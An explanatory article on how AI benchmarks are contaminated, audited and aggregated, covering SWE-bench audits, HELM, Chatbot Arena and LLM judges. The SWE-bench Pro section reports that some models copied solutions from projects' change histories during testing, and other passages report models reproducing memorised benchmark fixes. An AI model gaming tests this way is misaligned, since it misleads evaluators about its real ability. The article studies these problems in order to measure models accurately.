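There is good evidence that the scores reflect a real improvement. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned, which is hard to explain as luck. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

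ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, also thought the advance was probably genuine. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the main unknown was how robust the ability is outside such tests.

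### How researchers detect contamination

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on text collected from the web, where benchmark makers often publish their questions. Other people then copy the questions into papers, code repositories and forum posts, sometimes with the answers.

The simplest way to find test items in the training data is to look for shared text. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI flagged test items that had a run of about 13 words in common with the training data. The check requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. It also misses paraphrases and translations, and can flag an item whose source passage was in the data but whose answer wasn't.

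Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to do without the training data. Many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, but one that has memorized part of the file does. So they computed the probability the model gave to the whole file in its published order, and then to shuffled versions. In its simplest form the test gives

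$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

If the model assigns a higher probability to the test set in its published order than in any of 999 random shuffles, $p$ is 1 in 1,000, which is strong evidence that the model saw the file in training. Oren and colleagues tried this on a model after deliberately adding test sets to its training data. It worked well for sets that appeared ten or more times, but not for those that appeared once. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and it can't detect questions that reached the training data separately and out of order.

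Neither method shows how much contamination raised a score. To measure that, researchers can compare scores on the old test with scores on a new, closely matched one. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorization. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests, so contamination was not the main reason for their high GSM8K scores.

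GSM1k and the models tested on it are long out of date. The most detailed recent evidence comes from a programming test.

### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public software project, along with the code from before the fix. The model has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Many tasks in the original version were faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models.

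Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks. It audited 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the rate of flaws among the other 362 may well be much lower.

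Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too strict. In one task, a diagram tool had to be changed to recognize Python's type labels, but the tests accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report. Other tasks had tests that checked for fixes to bugs not described in their reports. A model that failed every flawed task could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

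GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the bug report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that the software had perhaps added such a setting around version 4.1, so the model was using information from later release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the answers, so a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed them in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the extent of the contamination is unclear. It also said models were more likely to solve problems they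 had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

In July 2026, less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher had counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had counted 249.

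*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, had already reported problems in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient, some of which barely checked the requested feature. OpenAI put more emphasis on tests that were too strict, perhaps because the two audits chose their tasks differently. OpenAI's automated filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help find correct solutions that the tests rejected but are of little use for finding bad solutions that passed.

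Some models also cheated during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. This inflates scores in the same way as contamination of the training data. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes patches against such exploits and warns that more capable models may find new ones.

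Strict tests were probably not the whole problem. If the 30% of tasks that OpenAI considered broken were all impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so the broken tasks it passed must have made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, memory and copying could all have contributed.

### Weak tests and real gains

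Akhtar and colleagues described saturation as neutral in itself. If a valid test measures a well-defined skill and the best models get nearly everything right, the obvious explanation is that they have the skill. Saturation is a problem when the models still differ in ways that the test is too small, too narrow or too faulty to detect.

The best way to tell these cases apart is to test models on new questions. If scores hold up on items that nobody could have seen, as they did for the leading models on GSM1k, memorization is not the main explanation. Construct validity is still in question, since two matched tests can share the same flaw. To check it, researchers have to test whether the skill carries over to different kinds of tasks, including real work.

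Reading the answers also helps show whether scores reflect ability, but auditors need to check the passes as well as the failures. A model is better than its score if most of its remaining failures are correct answers that the test rejected, and worse if many of its passes are incomplete or copied. SWE-bench Pro had both kinds of error, which don't necessarily cancel out and may affect some models more than others.

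A faulty benchmark can still show large improvements. SWE-bench Pro's best score rose by 57 points. If 30% of its tasks were broken, they could account for at most 30 of those points, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. Some of that remainder could reflect memorization or copying, but much of it is probably a real gain in programming ability. The benchmark is still a poor guide to which of two current models is better when they are only two or three points apart, because the broken tasks alone could easily reverse their order.

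## HELM, human votes and LLM judges: how evaluation practice changed

In November 2022, five months after the Metasurvey closed, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. It addressed critics' existing complaints that benchmarks were arbitrary collections of tasks and that leaderboards rewarded only accuracy. A project of this size must have been under way before the survey, so it wasn't a reaction to the results.

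### HELM's grid of scenarios and measures

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, first listed the uses and qualities of language models that someone might want to test. They then chose a subset they could afford, and named what they had left out, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English. Their 16 core scenarios were combinations of a task, a subject area and a language, though the only language was English. On each scenario they tried to take seven kinds of measure:

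- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time
- robustness to changes such as typos
- fairness, for example whether accuracy survives a change of dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 core scenarios and 7 metrics. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

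HELM's largest effect was on coverage. Before it, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting later tests by other researchers. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common in their original papers. Liang and colleagues raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organizations, which took $38,001 in fees and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. They gave every model the same simple prompts, because changes in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

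The extra measures were partly redundant, because more accurate models were usually also more robust and fairer. But there were large exceptions, which a leaderboard of accuracy alone would not have shown. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA came third at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text.

HELM also ranks models, so it did not do away with the competition that critics disliked. Its early leaderboards used the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. If $x_{is}$ is the score of model $i$ on scenario $s$, and there are $M$ models and $S$ scenarios, then

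$$W_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{\#\{j \neq i : x_{is} > x_{js}\}}{M-1}.$$

This avoids averaging scores in different units, but the result depends on which models are in the comparison. In this invented example, A leads B until two weaker models join:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 71 | 60 | 67% | 67% |
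| B | 70 | 70 | 80 | 33% | 78% |
| C | 65 | 65 | 65 | – | 44% |
| D | 64 | 64 | 64 | – | 11% |

A and B swapped places although no model's scores had changed. A developer could therefore affect the order at the top just by entering a few small models.

### How HELM narrowed, and then stopped

A year later the Stanford group found HELM "quite heavyweight". *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with nine scenarios that tested only capabilities. It added law, medicine and translation, and dropped the robustness and fairness tests because their results had followed accuracy so closely. It also dropped calibration, because many companies no longer let outsiders see the probabilities their models assign to words.

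HELM Lite kept the mean win rate, though Liang and colleagues warned that it can't be interpreted without knowing which models are being compared. GPT-4 came first overall, but much smaller models beat it on some scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower than GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions, and a chatty answer could lose marks even if it was correct. That penalty is reasonable if another program has to read the answer, but chattiness matters much less to a person.

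Safety evaluation got its own leaderboard in 2024, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety*. *HELM Safety* cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers and testers had used on leading models by March 2024. Publishing more benchmarks had not produced comparable results, the same coverage problem that HELM was built to address for capabilities.

Later leaderboards also changed how they combined scores. HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM released in September 2025 to test models on very long documents, ranks models by their mean score across five equally weighted tasks. Adding a model no longer changes the order of the others, but the mean again combines scores in different units. The 11 models ranged from 0.110 to 0.176 on the summarization task, which uses a word-overlap score, and from 0.35 to 0.70 on one of the question-answering tasks. The best summarizer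 therefore gains at most 0.013 over the worst in the overall mean, while the best model on that question-answering task gains 0.07. Llama 4 Scout had the highest summarization score but ranked eighth overall.

The ranking also closely matched that of HELM Capabilities, the group's general leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Handling long documents may depend on general ability, or the new tests may not have isolated the skill they were meant to measure, which is the problem of discriminant validity again.

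Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) used seven Arabic benchmarks, one of which has a language model grade the answers. CRFM built the leaderboard with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first. CRFM also switched off models' step-by-step reasoning and excluded models that can't work without it, so the ranking leaves out some strong competitors. But the prompts and answers are public, so others can check the result.

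Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" with continuous updates. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since June 1, 2026, and will not add new evaluations to the leaderboards. The software remains available, and the volunteers still accept code for notable new models and tests. But the public rankings will become steadily less useful, since the strongest models of late 2026 came out after the updates stopped.

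### Chatbot Arena: ranking models by votes

In the 2022–2023 interviews, an industry researcher complained that academic benchmarks were not real tasks. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere launched in 2023, lets users supply the tasks. A user types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Because the requests keep changing, a developer can't train a model on a fixed answer key.

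The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s for paired comparisons. If models $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 20 points above only 53%. The ratings are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one, so adding weak models distorts the ratings less than it distorts the mean win rate.

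The formula assumes that one number per model can account for everybody's preferences. If programmers prefer one model and people who want advice prefer another, the ranking depends on who visits the site. Voters may also favor a long, neatly formatted answer without checking whether it is right. Votes are useful for learning which answers people like in a product, but they are weaker evidence of a model's ability.

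The most serious criticism came in 2025 from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will be partly luck. With $N$ versions of true rating $R$, and chance errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected top score is

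$$E[\max] = R + c_N\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is about 2 for 27 versions. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the winner will look about 20 points better than it is.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% combined. Developers can train on these conversations. In the paper's experiments, doing so improved scores by up to 112% in relative terms on a test built from similar requests.

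The operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair if some submitted more than others. They said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use, and they disputed some of the paper's figures. Their reply is partly convincing, because if the 27 versions really differ, choosing the one that people prefer gives users a better-liked model, and new votes after release will correct for luck. But developers with more data still have an advantage, and there is still an incentive to tune a model to voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for a version of Llama 4 that it had adapted for conversation and did not release. The version it did release ranked far lower.

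### LLM judges and their agreement with people

Votes are slow to collect, and few research teams have a website popular enough to gather them. The faster alternative in 2022 was an automatic metric such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. These metrics give a lower score to a good answer that uses different words. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts, can accept a paraphrase and doesn't need a reference.

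Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, from the group that built Chatbot Arena, made LLM judges popular in 2023. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that LLM judges tended to favor answers in a particular position, longer answers, and possibly their own. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. The models in the study are now several generations old, so the exact rates are out of date, but reversing the order is still a simple precaution.

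Newer evidence suggests that an LLM judge's reliability depends on what it assesses. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, collected published comparisons between LLM judges and people from 70 papers that they read by hand. (NLG is natural language generation.) The correlations were moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between studies.

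A low correlation isn't always the judge's fault, because people also disagree about fluency. If $r$ is how closely the judge's underlying opinion follows that of people, and $\rho_J$ and $\rho_H$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, then the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho_J\,\rho_H}.$$

With a judge reliability of 0.9 and a human reliability of 0.4, even a perfect $r$ of 1 would appear as 0.6. An observed 0.4 would then correspond to an $r$ of about 0.67. Modern models also rarely write clumsy sentences, which leaves little variation in fluency for human raters or LLM judges to detect. The low figures are a good reason to check a judge on each quality separately, but they don't prove that judges can't recognize fluent writing.

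### What researchers do in their papers

Yang and colleagues also measured how quickly practice changed. They gathered 14,171 papers from four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025 and had three language models answer questions about each paper's evaluation methods. After a further check by a fourth model, they kept 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of these papers before 2023 and 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, and automatic metrics stayed near 95%.

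Language models labelled the papers, and people checked a sample of 110. The final labels matched the human labels 95% of the time for LLM judges and 90% for human evaluation. Most errors were false positives, and many came from papers that weren't about text generation, some of which were later filtered out. The rise in the use of LLM judges from 1% to 46% is far too large for such errors to explain, but the 8-point fall in human evaluation is less certain.

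The shares also depend on which papers one counts. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) manually reviewed papers from 2023 and found human evaluation in 59 of the 102 that evaluated a system. Another review, cited in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, found human evaluation in only 21 of 115 ACL papers from 2022–2024. That review wasn't limited to text generation, where human judgment is most useful.

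Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used LLM judges, 433 also used human evaluation, but only 254, or 37% of the 679, compared the two. The abstract's figure of "fewer than 8%" is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no LLM judge to check. About three quarters of the 179 papers that used both without comparing them measured at least one quality both ways, so a comparison would probably have taken little extra work. A team can rely on an earlier test of the same judge on the same quality, but many researchers seem to have trusted their judges without such evidence.

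After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with LLM judges were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than those without, which suggests that LLM judges did not simply replace people. Papers from 2025 were 14% less likely to include human evaluation than papers from 2020, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Together, these ratios imply that a 2025 paper with an LLM judge was about 10% more likely to include human evaluation than a 2020 paper without one (1.28 × 0.86 = 1.10).

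This is evidence against LLM judges simply replacing human evaluation, but it doesn't rule that out. Researchers who adopt LLM judges may be the ones who care most about evaluation, and they might have done even more human evaluation without them. In question answering, human evaluation dropped sharply as LLM judges spread. Part of the overall fall in human evaluation also comes from the growing share of question-answering papers, which are about half as likely as other papers to use it.

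The old metrics remained in use. BLEU appeared in 87% of the papers on machine translation, and COMET, a trained scorer that takes account of meaning, has been the second most common metric in that field since 2022. Keeping BLEU helps researchers compare new results with older ones. But Schmidtová and colleagues found no stated reason for 77% of the metric uses they examined, and about 64% of the papers using BLEU didn't say which implementation they had used, although different versions give different scores.

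Researchers also began using metrics for purposes they weren't intended for. Antoine (2026), in *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks*, cites ROUGE, another word-overlap score, designed for short news summaries. Some researchers now report it as evidence that a model's answers are factually correct. But a wrong answer can still score well, because "The meeting is on Thursday" shares nearly every word with "The meeting is on Tuesday."

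### Whether research culture changed

The instructions for ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles most submissions to ACL conferences, now warn reviewers against rejecting a paper because it doesn't beat the state of the art. They say that state-of-the-art results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, and that a paper may instead improve efficiency or fairness. This is close to what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted. The NLP researcher Anna Rogers was already criticizing "reject-if-not-SOTA" reviewing in 2020, before the survey. The rule shows that organizers recognize the problem, but there seem to be no figures on whether reviewers follow it.

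Conferences also have authors complete checklists on whether they reported details such as their code and settings. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 responses to the checklist that ACL conferences introduced in 2020 and found that authors reported more of this information afterward. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their criticisms into 22 recurring concerns, including construct validity and the misuse of leaderboards. But many of these concerns don't appear explicitly in institutional checklists. An author can therefore report an experiment completely and satisfy every checklist item, but still use a test that doesn't measure what the paper claims.

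The best before-and-after evidence on attitudes comes from the matched reproducibility surveys of 2022 and 2024, which found only limited improvement. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* found no significant change in the answers to any single question, apart from a background question about students' degrees. When two outside annotators grouped the answers into three broader categories, attempts to reproduce research and awareness of reproducibility's importance both showed significant rises, but steps to make one's own work reproducible did not. Even the two rises are modest evidence, because pooling several answers from each person can make a small shift look more certain than it is.

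Some individual answers moved the wrong way, though not significantly. The share of reviewers who said they had commented on reproducibility fell by about 10 points, to 56%. By 2024, 97% thought that work in their field should be easy to recreate, and 9% were happy with how the field handled this. People may also describe their own habits too generously. Of the 108 respondents who had carried out human evaluations, 60% said they usually did so alongside automatic metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the 21 papers out of 115.

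Incentives may explain some of the gap between opinion and practice. In the 2024 survey, 64% said they would submit more reproduction studies if conferences reserved places for them. Such studies are needed because, of the 120 respondents who had tried to reproduce someone else's work, only three said they always got broadly the same results.

In *I am worried by NLP research culture* (Reiter, 2026), Ehud Reiter, a specialist in text generation who helped run those surveys, argues that the culture is worse than in 1990 because many people now care more about how many papers they publish than about scientific findings. Reiter's other complaints include meaningless benchmarks, obsolete metrics, a fixation on beating leaderboards and little interest in real-world effects. Reiter also reports that ACL rejected 100 submissions in 2026 because they cited papers that didn't exist, and that some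 reviewers dismiss any work that doesn't use neural networks.

Antoine cites Reiter's estimate that about 0.1% of the papers in the ACL's archive evaluate a system's impact in actual use. Reiter and colleagues did such an evaluation in the early 2000s, when they tested a program that wrote personalized letters to smokers in a trial with over 2,500 participants. They counted how many people quit, which comparing the letters with a reference text could not have shown, and found that the personalized letters worked no better than a standard one.

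The broader claim of decline since 1990 rests mainly on one person's memory of a much smaller field. Reiter makes an exception for the community around INLG, a specialist conference on text generation, and says its culture is much better. Other researchers' counts of evaluation practices show little sign of that difference. Schmidtová and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE were proportionately more common at INLG than in ACL's text-generation papers, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between INLG and ACL in the use of human evaluation.
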